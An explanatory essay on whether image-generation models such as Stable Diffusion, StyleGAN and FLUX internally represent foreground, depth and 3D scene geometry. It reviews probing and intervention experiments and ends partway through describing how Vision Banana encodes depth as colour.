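# Do image-generation models represent objects and three-dimensional scenes, and how does the evidence differ from that for language models?

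## What would it mean for an image model to represent objects and depth?

An image model is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a text prompt. It is trained on photographs and other two-dimensional images, mostly with captions but ordinarily without any record of distances or outlines of objects. Yet the pictures it produces look like views of three-dimensional scenes. A car stands on a road, covers part of the shopfront behind it and casts a shadow in roughly the right direction. One possible explanation is that the network has formed an internal description of the scene, with objects, a foreground, a background and distances. Another is that it has learned a very large number of two-dimensional patterns and combines them well enough that the result looks like a scene.

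In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether a network that turns the phrase "car in the street" into a picture has only memorised correlations between words and pixel values, or has learned something about cars, roads and how they usually go together. Tracing such a prompt through the network shows where it could form an internal description.

### From prompt to picture

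Chen and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion, an open-source model with millions of users. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced its design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to avoid the computation needed to run every step on full-sized images. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that restores it. The diffusion steps run on the compressed array, called the latent. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), the usual compression factor is 8 along each side, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell. The latent has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, and most of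 what is lost is fine detail that a viewer would hardly notice.

A second network, the denoiser, learns to work on latents. The training procedure takes the latent of a captioned image and mixes in random noise ε, at a strength that depends on a step number t. The denoiser f then has to estimate the noise from the spoiled latent zₜ, the step number and the caption y. Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate:

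average of ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, y)‖²

Nothing in the formula mentions objects or distance. Whatever the network comes to encode about either is a by-product of estimating noise.

To generate an image from the prompt "a car in the street", the trained system first uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into a list of vectors. (Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.) The system then fills the latent with random noise. The denoiser estimates the noise from the noisy latent and the text vectors, and the system removes part of it. This is one denoising step, and its output is the input to the next. Chen and colleagues used 15 steps, while some earlier diffusion models needed as many as 1,000. After the last step, the decoder converts the latent to pixels in a single pass.

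In each denoising step, convolutions combine each cell of the grid with its immediate neighbours. Self-attention compares every position with every other and passes information between them, so the cells where a bumper is forming can affect distant cells where the rear wheel will go. Cross-attention connects positions to words. Each position produces a query, and each word vector produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of that word's value the position receives. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), the word "cat" connects most strongly to the cat's region of the image and "bird" to the bird's. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the mainly convolutional denoiser with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The transformer applies attention to patches of the latent throughout.

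Self-attention matters for depth because judging depth takes information from across the whole picture. Whether a patch of grey is nearby road or distant wall depends on its surroundings, often on parts of the image far from the patch. Chen and colleagues found a readable signal for depth inside Stable Diffusion. It was clearer in the self-attention layers than in the convolutional ones, and they gave depth's dependence on the whole picture as the likely reason. The numbers that such inner layers compute are the network's activations, which are distinct from the latent. If the model has a description of the scene, it should be somewhere among these activations.

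A language model instead predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and normally doesn't change text it has already produced. A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, so the car and the street take shape together. It is trained to predict an array of continuous values covering every part of the image, whereas a language model is trained to predict one discrete piece of text at a time.

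### Four claims inside "it understands 3D"

People who say that an image model understands 3D may mean several things, some of which could be true of a model without the others. Marr (1977) gives a usable definition of representation in *Representing Visual Information*, a survey of early vision research at MIT: the important point is that a representation makes certain information explicit. A photograph of a street contains evidence about distance, in the sizes of things and the convergence of the kerbs, but no number in the file stands for distance. By this definition, a model represents depth if something in its activations stands for distance.

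The most modest claim is that the model separates foreground from background, encoding whether each pixel belongs to the car or to everything else. This takes no geometry. A plywood car in front of a painted street has a foreground and a background, and in many portrait photographs sharpness alone tells the two apart, because the background is out of focus. A model could mark the sharp region in the middle without encoding how far away it is or which way its surfaces slope. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) reports a mild case of this in SAM, a model trained for segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). SAM draws accurate boundaries, but the estimates of surface orientation extracted from it were less detailed than those from the best models.

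Viewer-centred geometry is more demanding because it includes the depth and orientation of each visible surface from one viewpoint. For example, the bonnet is four metres away and tilted upwards, and the shopfront is twelve metres away and vertical. Marr called this kind of description the 2½-D sketch. Its depths can be stored in a depth map, an image-sized array of distances, but it leaves out the side of the car that faces away. View-independent geometry, as in Marr's 3-D model, describes a shape in coordinates attached to the object, so the description holds from any viewpoint.

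Stable Diffusion seems to represent a good deal of viewer-centred geometry but much less view-independent geometry. When El Banani and colleagues tested models for depth and surface orientation, it came second only to DINOv2. They also tested whether each model's activations could be used to match points between two pictures of the same object taken from different angles. Stable Diffusion was among the best models for the smallest changes of angle and among the worst for the largest. When it made errors on chairs, it tended to match a leg to a different leg in the same part of the picture, as if its activations encoded "chair leg, on the right" but not which leg it was.

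However, matching points across views is an imperfect measure of how much 3D information a model represents. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) reports that DINOv2 matches points very well, but that rather little of a scene's overall 3D shape can be recovered from its features. It also reports that diffusion models match points less well than other models with the same amount of 3D information. Stable Diffusion's poor score may therefore exaggerate how much 3D information it lacks.

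Object binding means representing that certain parts or regions belong to the same object. For example, a model binds if it represents the bonnet to the left of a lamp post and the boot to its right as parts of one car that continues behind the post. This requires more than accurate geometry. A laser scan of a street can be accurate from every viewpoint and still show the tyres and the asphalt as one continuous surface, with nothing to mark where the car ends. A model might also join the two visible halves of the car correctly without encoding any distances.

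The hidden parts of objects raise questions of both geometry (where the surfaces are) and binding (which object they belong to). *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (2026) addresses the geometry with layered depth images, which record for each pixel the distance to the first surface along the line of sight and to the surfaces behind it. Simple readouts from networks built for 3D reconstruction predicted these layers with a relative error of 0.167 in the better case, compared with 0.319 for the dataset average. Those networks do not generate images, however, and even perfect depth predictions would not show whether the second surface is the far side of the same object or the front of another.

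### What would count as evidence

For each of these properties, we can ask whether it can be decoded from the activations, whether the model uses it when generating images, and whether it holds in unfamiliar cases.

Decodability is the easiest to establish. Researchers test for it with a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another network's activations. They run the image model on many pictures, record the activations a at some layer, and fit a map such as d = Wa + b to predict the depth d at each position. The image model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts depth accurately on new pictures, the activations contain information about depth.

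Most researchers prefer a linear probe, because a more powerful one could compute depth itself from whatever information about the picture reaches that layer. El Banani and colleagues used a more flexible probe because they thought it unclear why a model should store geometry linearly. A large network also has so many activations that some will correlate with depth by chance, so Chen and colleagues also fitted their probes to a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights and used its score as the baseline.

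A model may not use a property even if a probe can decode it. To test whether it does, researchers perform an intervention, which means they deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Chen and colleagues pause the network partway through a denoising step and adjust the activations until the probe's output is a different map, for example one with the car further to the left. Generation then continues with the same prompt and starting noise. If the car in the finished picture has moved to the left, those activations helped to place it. A careful experiment also includes edits of similar size in unrelated directions, since almost any large disturbance will change the picture somehow.

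The remaining test is whether the representation remains accurate outside the conditions in which the researcher found it. Researchers usually test probes on pictures with the same range of viewpoints as the pictures used to fit them. Within that range, a shortcut can work as well as a real representation of objects or depth.

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, applied all of these tests to one property, the direction from which a camera views a pair of objects. The scenes contain a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor. For every camera position, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and focal length until the centres of the spheres fall on the same two pixels, so the direction can't be inferred from where the spheres appear in the image. The only cues are apparent size, shading, shadows and the look of the floor. Linear probes on eight vision models, four of them diffusion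 models, recovered the direction in new scenes with an average error below 7 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small network that Ding trained only on measurements of the spheres and their shadows had an error of 3.6 degrees.

The measurement-based network and the probes on the vision models performed differently only when the camera moved outside the range used for fitting. The network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the probe's error stayed at roughly 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the eight vision models and was 22 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3. The probes were therefore reading more than a handful of measurements that anyone could take from the image.

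Ding then intervened on PixArt-α, a diffusion model built on a transformer. At one layer, the activations represent the viewing direction in a two-dimensional plane. Erasing that plane raised the error of a probe at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, while erasing six other dimensions with at least as much variance raised it only to 9. Later layers evidently use the plane. Yet when Ding rewrote it throughout generation to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees, the view in the finished picture turned by at most 7. The material of the spheres, the shadows and the texture of the floor changed. Ding's explanation is that the plane belongs to the activations for the spheres, whereas the viewpoint of a picture depends on evidence spread over the floor, the shadows and the background.

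"The model uses it" can thus mean that later layers depend on the information, or that changing the information changes the picture in the intended way. PixArt-α showed only that later layers depend on it. The probe also succeeded on viewpoints that were new to it, but the vision models' training data may well have included similar ones. When Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects, no model kept a single plane that worked for all scenes, and probes on the diffusion transformers did worse than chance outside the familiar range.

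### Why expect geometry at all?

The main argument for expecting such representations, which does not depend on any of these experiments, is that they help a network summarise its training photographs. It has to summarise them because it has far too few weights to store them whole. Its position is similar to that of a programmer trying to produce street photographs with a short program. The programmer could list how a car looks at each size and in each part of the frame, then do the same for buses, lamp posts and pedestrians. Or the programmer could apply a single rule to everything, that an object's height in the picture equals its real height times the focal length divided by its distance. Under this rule, a car or a pedestrian at 20 metres appears half as tall as the same one at 10. The rule is much shorter than the list and covers cases that the list leaves out.

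Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction, formalises this preference for brevity. It considers every program that could have produced the data and weights each by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so short programs dominate. If training even loosely resembles this, a network trained on enough photographs should learn something like perspective, occlusion and depth, and generate pictures by a kind of rendering. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea, treating compression as a universal principle for learning from data, including images.

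The rival expectation is that the model uses a large collection of local rules. It places asphalt texture below tyre texture and a dark smudge under a car, and it draws kerbs so that they converge. Each rule works within a small region, and the resulting image resembles a skilful photomontage.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, formalised a version of this idea. A diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so any original picture must come from some limit on what the network can learn. They identify two such limits in small convolutional networks. Each position has access only to a neighbourhood around it, and the same rule applies at every position. From these limits they derive a formula that generates pictures directly from the training images, without training a network.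 Each patch of noise moves towards the training patches it most resembles, and different regions can end up matching patches from different images. Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 pixels. The formula then yields a vast number of blotchy black-and-white patterns that look like neither training image, in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 square around it.

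Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula's output with that of real networks given the same starting noise. On four standard sets of small images, the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the best-matching networks' images (a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96), and it even reproduced errors such as the occasional pair of trousers with three legs. We therefore don't need to suppose that these networks represent objects or depth, but they are very small and have no self-attention. For a network with self-attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, and the network often appeared to form a coherent foreground object from part of the mosaic that the formula predicted.

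Larger models may do some of each. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, restricted self-attention between image patches to a small neighbourhood in two diffusion transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3. This changed the denoiser's output substantially only during part of the process, which for Stable Diffusion 3 was near the noisy beginning. That was also when the prompt made the most difference. One plausible reading is that these models use the whole image to settle a picture's content and arrangement, and fill in much of the rest from local patterns. Dependence on distant regions doesn't show that the models represent geometry, since a purely two-dimensional layout would need it as well.

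The weak point in the short-description argument is the inference that training will find the most compact solution. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in whatever direction lowers the error, ending at whichever good-enough solution this process happens to reach. It does not try programs in order of length. The network has the same number of weights whether they encode one rule of perspective or several hundred special cases, so an untidy solution carries no direct penalty as long as it fits. Solomonoff induction also ignores running time, whereas a denoiser must finish its computation in a fixed number of layers. Training may still favour simple solutions, but experiments are needed to establish how strongly.

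*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where ordinary training reproduced a picture exactly without finding a compact solution, even though one existed. The study used tiny networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so running a network on every coordinate draws a picture. The behaviour of each inner unit can be shown as a picture too. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images over many generations by selecting the ones they found interesting. Its inner units are orderly, and changing a single weight tends to vary some recognisable feature. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network by the ordinary method to draw the same skull. Its inner units were disorganised, which they liken to spaghetti code. Regularities that one mechanism could have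 handled were split among several, and features that should have been independent affected one another.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large image models, and Kumar and colleagues offer the extension as a hypothesis. A network trained on millions of street scenes can reuse a rule of perspective in nearly all of them, so it has more to gain from general rules than a network trained to draw one skull. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes adding a term to the training objective that is meant to produce the orderly kind of representation. The extra term would be unnecessary if standard training reliably produced that kind of representation.

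Even an ideal search for short descriptions would favour some of the four properties over others, because training scores each photograph separately. Distances to the visible surfaces help describe almost any photograph of a street, since they jointly determine sizes, overlaps and shadows. The shape of a car's far side helps only indirectly, through other photographs that show similar cars from behind, and the training objective doesn't require two views of the same car to agree. The argument is therefore strongest for foreground and viewer-centred depth, and much weaker for view-independent shape.

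## Can depth and foreground be read from a model's activations, and does the model use them?

Chen and colleagues looked in Stable Diffusion for foreground and viewer-centred depth, the two properties that the compression argument favours. They probed version 1.4, which was trained without depth maps, for each property and then intervened on its activations.

### Probing Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, each from a different prompt and different starting noise. A generated picture has no real scene behind it to measure, so the correct answers had to come from other networks. The foreground labels came from TRACER, which outlines the most eye-catching object in an image, and the depth maps from MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single image. MiDaS depth values are relative and inverse, so they have no unit such as metres, and higher values mean nearer.

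They then discarded pictures that were sexual or violent, had almost no depth (such as black-and-white comic art), contained no object that TRACER could find, or were visibly corrupted (about a tenth of the total). They used 246 of the remaining 617 to fit the probes and 371 to test them.

The probes are very small. At a layer with a 16 by 16 grid, each cell has 1,280 activations, so the linear depth probe needs only 1,280 weights:

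predicted depth = Interp(W a)

Here a is the cell's activations, W is the weights, and Interp enlarges the 16 by 16 result to the size of the picture. The foreground probe has two sets of weights, one to score "object" and one to score "background", and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The same weights apply at every cell, so a probe can't learn by itself that objects tend to be in the middle. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 denoising steps.

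They scored the foreground probe with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two regions A and B overlap:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose TRACER marks 100 pixels as car, the probe marks 80, and 72 pixels are in both sets. The Dice coefficient is then 2 × 72 / (100 + 80), or 0.80. Identical regions score 1, and regions with no overlap score 0. For depth, the measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across pixels. Because MiDaS depths are relative, an RMSE is useful mainly for comparison with another RMSE.

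| Activations probed | Denoising step | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image decoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image decoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The image decoder has its own self-attention layer, but a linear probe for depth on the decoder did only a little better than one on a randomised denoiser. Depth could still be recovered by a good enough vision network, because by step 15 the latent fixes the whole picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a network produces a picture from some set of activations, those activations must contain enough information to work out whatever is visible in it. Finding the information is therefore expected, and the important question is how the network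 encodes it. The denoiser evidently encodes depth more explicitly than the picture itself does, as Marr's definition of representation requires.

The probes also worked before the decoded image was recognizable. Their accuracy rose steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. In one example, the foreground probe outlined the object at step 2, when the decoded image still looked like noise and TRACER found nothing in it. In another, the depth probe recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, whereas MiDaS failed on the decoded image until step 11. This comparison somewhat favours the denoiser, because it was trained on noisy images and MiDaS was not. But the labels describe the finished image, so by step 5 the model had largely determined where things would be and how far away. *LINA* (2025) likewise reports that a diffusion model sets the structure of an image in the earliest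 steps and mainly refines texture after that.

### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the foreground object. In a picture 512 pixels wide, they shifted TRACER's mask of the object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and 90 to 120 vertically, and used the shifted mask as the target.

They then ran the generation again and paused it at a self-attention layer. The probe, with its weights frozen, predicted a mask from those activations, and a loss L measured how far the prediction was from the target. The next step was to compute the gradient of this loss:

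g = ∂L(probe(a), target) / ∂a

The gradient for each activation measures how quickly the loss would change with a small change in that activation. The Adam optimisation method used these gradients to adjust the activations until the probe's prediction matched the target. Every later layer and step then used the altered values.

For the foreground, they edited the self-attention layers in the second half of the denoiser at only the first five steps. Editing more steps made almost no difference, and editing only late steps could not move the object. For depth, they shifted the whole depth map in the same way, filled the gap at the edge by repeating the nearest values, and edited all the self-attention layers at the first three steps. Each property had 1,855 trials, with five targets for each of the 371 test pictures.

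In the edited pictures, the foreground object had a median Dice coefficient of 0.69 with the target, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. For depth, the median RMSE fell from 1.02 to 0.63. The original pictures scored as high as 0.46 because foreground objects are large enough to overlap the target even when they are in the wrong place. For example, a square 300 pixels wide that moves 100 pixels across and 100 down still overlaps its old position by 200 by 200 pixels, which gives a Dice coefficient of 0.44. The rise to 0.69 therefore represents a substantial move, though the object often didn't fill the target exactly.

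It is less clear whether the depth edit acted on a representation of depth. Both kinds of edit shift a pattern across the picture. Moving a car's silhouette and its depth values 100 pixels to the left also changes the two-dimensional layout, so a model that encoded only outlines might respond in much the same way.

A better test would move something along the line of sight, and Chen and colleagues tried this on a few pictures. They copied an object's part of the depth map to another place in the map, then gradually increased the copy's depth. A second object appeared in the right place and receded as its depth increased. However, they also shrank the copy to respect perspective, so the smaller outline may explain why the object looked smaller. In some pictures the object also went out of focus as it receded, which is harder to explain by its outline. They edited each depth map by hand and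 did not measure the effect across the dataset.

### How specific was the edit?

Chen and colleagues compared the edited pictures with unedited ones, but not with pictures that had received an equally large edit in an unrelated direction. Random damage is not a plausible explanation of the result, because it is unlikely to move an object to a chosen spot. But the edit may have moved the object by changing something other than the variable that the probe reads.

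The way the edit is optimized is a specific reason to suspect this. With a linear probe, the gradient at each cell points along one direction, fixed by the probe's weights, and simple gradient descent would move the activations only along that direction. Adam, however, rescales the gradient separately for each activation, so activations that barely affect the probe's prediction can change about as much as those that affect it most. The edit therefore also moves the activations in other directions, some of which may encode what the object is or what texture belongs there. Even the probe's own direction may partly encode "there is a car here", since the object and the foreground occupy the same region in most pictures.

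*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a narrower kind of edit. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each set of activations using only a few entries from a dictionary of concepts. To place an object in one quarter of the picture, the method sets that object's concepts to a chosen strength inside the quarter and to zero elsewhere. This makes it easier to tell which directions have changed, but the edit targets where an object appears in the frame, not how far away it is.

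Bau and colleagues carried out interventions with a better control five years before the Stable Diffusion experiment. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. The generator is trained to make pictures that a second network, trained alongside it, struggles to tell from real ones. Bau and colleagues examined individual units, meaning single channels of a layer, in GANs trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. They compared the parts of the picture where each unit was strongly active with a segmentation of the picture. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. Units that matched objects were common in the middle layers, while later layers mostly had units for edges, colours and materials.

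Setting 20 of a layer's 512 units to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows from images of conference rooms, depending on which 20 were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared, perhaps because the GAN had learned that a conference room always has them. Switching on the units for doors added a door to a building, with a size, material and orientation that suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door, so later layers must combine the signal for a door with information about its surroundings.

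In a control experiment, Bau and colleagues switched off a different set of 20 units, which they had linked to visual glitches. This reduced the generated images' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17, so the effect depended on which units they chose, not how many. The GAN experiments are strong evidence that a generator can have internal variables for kinds of object and use them to draw, but they provide no comparable evidence about depth.

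An earlier paper, *DAG* (2022), intervened on depth in diffusion models in a rather different way. Kim, Jang and colleagues argued that these models often produce rooms with ambiguous depth and cluttered layouts. They trained two small non-linear networks to predict depth from a frozen denoiser's activations, one using five blocks of the denoiser and the other a single block. The five-block predictor gave usable depth maps early in generation. At each denoising step, they computed the squared difference between the two predictions and nudged the noisy image in the direction that reduced it. They reported that the resulting pictures had more plausible geometry.

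Kim and colleagues' result suggests that a denoiser can encode depth without fully using it. If ordinary generation already used all of the model's depth information, making two readings of that information agree should not have improved the geometry. Their test differs from the edits to Stable Diffusion because they altered the image rather than the activations and had no target depth map for the image to match.

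### Labels, position and real scenes

The probe scores for Stable Diffusion measure agreement with TRACER and MiDaS, not accuracy. MiDaS is itself a network that infers depth from two-dimensional images and makes mistakes. If it always treated the lower part of a picture as nearer, a probe that did the same would score well.

The result is also limited because Chen and colleagues removed corrupted pictures. They had a good reason, since a depth network trained on natural images is unreliable on distorted ones. But a chair with impossible legs might come from a faulty internal depth map, or from a correct map that the later steps didn't follow. We can't distinguish these cases using the 617 remaining pictures, because most of them came out right.

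A probe may also be predicting depth partly from position in the frame, because the floor is usually at the bottom of a photograph and near the camera. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much position contributes, though it studied an image classifier and not a generator. On indoor scenes, a linear probe had an average error of 0.875 metres on the trained classifier and about 1.07 metres on a copy with random weights, which still carries information about position. Training had therefore reduced the error by only about a fifth. The gap between the trained and randomised versions of Stable Diffusion is much larger (0.47 against 0.95), so position is unlikely to explain most of that result. A predictor given only each cell's position would have been a stricter baseline.

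Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, used real photographs with annotations to avoid relying on other networks' labels. They added noise to each photograph, passed it through Stable Diffusion and averaged the activations over each marked region. A linear classifier then used the difference between two regions' averages to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question about the pair. They used 400 photographs to fit each classifier and 100 to choose the best layer and noise level, then tested it on separate photographs.

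The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in per cent. Each is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are vision models that don't generate pictures. VQGAN generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
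|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one object that something else divides? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
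| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion does well on depth, scene geometry, support and shadows, and less well on material and occlusion. The absolute scores are a little misleading because some questions are much easier than others. For depth, they used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and all the models except VQGAN scored above 97. On the question about perpendicular planes, Stable Diffusion scored only 86.0, but this was 14 points above OpenCLIP and 24 above VQGAN. I consider this result better evidence of geometry than the near-perfect depth score because it separates the models more clearly.

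The occlusion question, whether two visible pieces of, say, a sofa belong to the same sofa, comes closest to object binding. Stable Diffusion scored 84.8, only 6 points more than the weakest model in the table. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether Stable Diffusion doesn't encode this relation well or a linear classifier can't extract it.

This experiment shows that depth can be read from activations on real scenes with measured distances, which resolves most of the worry about MiDaS. But it involved no intervention, and the model was processing photographs rather than generating images. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP also score well, so a network can learn to encode these properties without learning to generate images. In every case the geometry is viewer-centred, so these results don't establish that the scene would stay consistent from another viewpoint.

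### Is it a peculiarity of Stable Diffusion?

Depth is readable in other generators too, although the methods differ. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, studied a GAN that generates bedrooms. In StyleGAN, a set of vectors w determines most of the picture G(w). They searched for a single offset d such that

G(w + d) = the depth map of G(w)

for every bedroom, without changing the network's weights. They found one, along with other offsets that produced maps of surface orientation, shading, underlying colour (albedo), and the positions of objects such as lamps and pillows. The search generally used about 2,000 generated bedrooms, though around 200 were often enough.

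The resulting depth maps had an average error of 0.102 relative to those of ZoeDepth, a specialised depth network, while four other depth networks had errors of 0.124 to 0.139. This comparison favours StyleGAN, because Bhattad and colleagues used ZoeDepth's maps as the target of the search. StyleGAN did clearly worse than the specialised networks on surface orientation.

Bhattad and colleagues tested whether StyleGAN is so flexible that some offset can produce almost any transformation of a picture. They looked for an offset that swaps the left and right halves, and found none. This is a rather weak control, because swapping halves moves everything, whereas a depth map keeps every object in place and only recolours it. StyleGAN might be good at recolouring in general and still be unable to swap halves.

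Their lighting experiment is more persuasive, because a map made by recolouring light and dark areas should change with the lighting. They generated 214 bedrooms under 16 kinds of lighting each and extracted the surface orientations every time. The orientations from specialised networks shifted by 8 degrees on average as the lighting changed, while StyleGAN's stayed nearly the same.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, looked for a method that would work on several types of generator. They kept each network's own weights W and added a small trainable correction to some of its layers, so that an activation a produces

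output = W a + W₁ W₂ a

W₁ and W₂ are narrow matrices, so they add few new weights. This technique, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, increased the size of Stable Diffusion by about 0.17%. With a separate set of corrections for each property, the network produced maps of depth, surface orientation, albedo or shading through the same decoder it normally uses for pictures. As few as 250 labelled images were enough to get credible maps of surface orientation. The method worked to some degree on VQGAN, two versions of StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion. It largely failed on a StyleGAN trained on ImageNet, a very varied image collection, but that model also produced poor pictures.

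Du and colleagues also fitted linear probes, which did much worse than LoRA. With 4,000 labelled images, the average error in surface orientation was 28.5 degrees for the linear probe and 20.3 for LoRA, and more images hardly helped the probe. Du and colleagues infer that the information is spread over many layers, so a probe on any one layer misses much of it. That may be right, but LoRA also changes the computation in those layers, so some of the improvement could come from new learning. LoRA is somewhere between a probe and the full retraining that other researchers have used to turn generators into depth estimators.

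Two comparisons by Du and colleagues limit how much the added weights could have learned on their own. LoRA failed to recover surface orientation when they applied it to a Stable Diffusion denoiser with random weights. On two of five measures, including RMSE for depth, the adapted model also did better on real scenes with measured geometry than the specialised networks that had supplied its training labels, so it can't simply have copied those networks' mistakes. They still describe it as "ambiguous" how generators use the information when they make a picture.

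### Diffusion transformers

Most of this evidence comes from older designs, and the transformers that replaced them may organise information differently. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion v1 shrinks its grid in stages and then enlarges it, so different layers work at different scales. A diffusion transformer such as FLUX works at one resolution throughout. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the internal representations of diffusion transformers as much less well understood.

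Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht's *MMDiff* (2026) is the most direct test of whether depth and foreground are still readable. They froze FLUX.1-dev, a model with 12 billion weights, and trained decoders to predict depth, foreground objects and object categories from its activations at four layers and four noise levels, from mostly noise to almost clean. On indoor photographs with measured depth, the average error was 11.8% of the true distance, and 95% of pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the correct value. DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, had an average error of 12.9% even after fine-tuning.

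Combining noise levels mattered far more for depth than for foreground. When Akarken and colleagues used only the almost clean level, the error in depth rose to 43.1%, while the foreground score, an overlap measure similar to Dice, fell only from 0.929 to 0.921. They attribute this to FLUX encoding the coarse layout at the noisy stages and fine detail at the clean ones. This fits the early appearance of depth in Stable Diffusion, although in that model a single late step was enough to read depth fairly well.

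However, their decoders have about 36 million weights in total, compared with 1,280 for a linear depth probe on one of Stable Diffusion's layers. They also include a small transformer that sets the weight of each noise level at each point in the picture. In a version that also used DINOv3's activations, removing this weighting cut the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 95% to 81%. Some of the accuracy must therefore come from the decoding. The same concern applies to *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, whose probe has four blocks of attention and can combine evidence from several frames.

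Linear probes can also extract useful information from diffusion transformers. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) found that probes do better on later layers and at lower noise levels, but it measured general representation quality, not scene depth. Ding's linear probes recovered camera direction from several diffusion transformers, at least in simple scenes. These models therefore probably encode some viewer-centred geometry in a simple form, but there is less evidence that they have a linear depth map like the one in Stable Diffusion v1.

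There is also less evidence that the models use depth. Akarken and colleagues read FLUX's activations without editing them, so their results don't show whether FLUX uses depth to set the size of a distant car. Ding's edit to PixArt-α barely changed the camera direction, but that may be harder to change than depth because it affects everything in the scene at once. A direct test would be to edit FLUX's internal depth map so that one object is farther away but its outline stays the same size, then check whether FLUX draws the object smaller.

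## What does it show that image generators can be retrained to measure depth and outline objects?

Du and colleagues got depth maps out of image generators by adding a small number of trainable weights. Other researchers have retrained generators more extensively, so that they take in a photograph and output a depth map or object outlines as a picture. The best of these perform about as well as networks designed for these tasks. One explanation is that the generator already represented depth and objects, and only had to learn to output them as pictures. But a large network with good general-purpose visual features might also learn these tasks quickly without having represented depth or objects beforehand.

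### Painting the answer

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a model called Vision Banana. Each training example consists of a photograph, an instruction and the picture the model should produce. For depth, that picture shows each distance as a colour.

Suppose the photograph shows a car bonnet 4 metres from the camera and a shopfront 12 metres away. Distances have no upper limit but colour values do, so the encoding first squeezes the distance d, in metres, into a number u between 0 and 1:

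u = 1 − 1 / (1 + d/10)²

This gives u = 0.49 for the bonnet and 0.79 for the shopfront. Each value is then converted to the colour that fraction of the way along a fixed path from black to white. The path runs along seven edges of the cube of all possible red, green and blue values.

To read the model's answer, a short program finds the point on the path nearest to each painted colour and reverses the formula:

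d = 10 × (1/√(1 − u) − 1)

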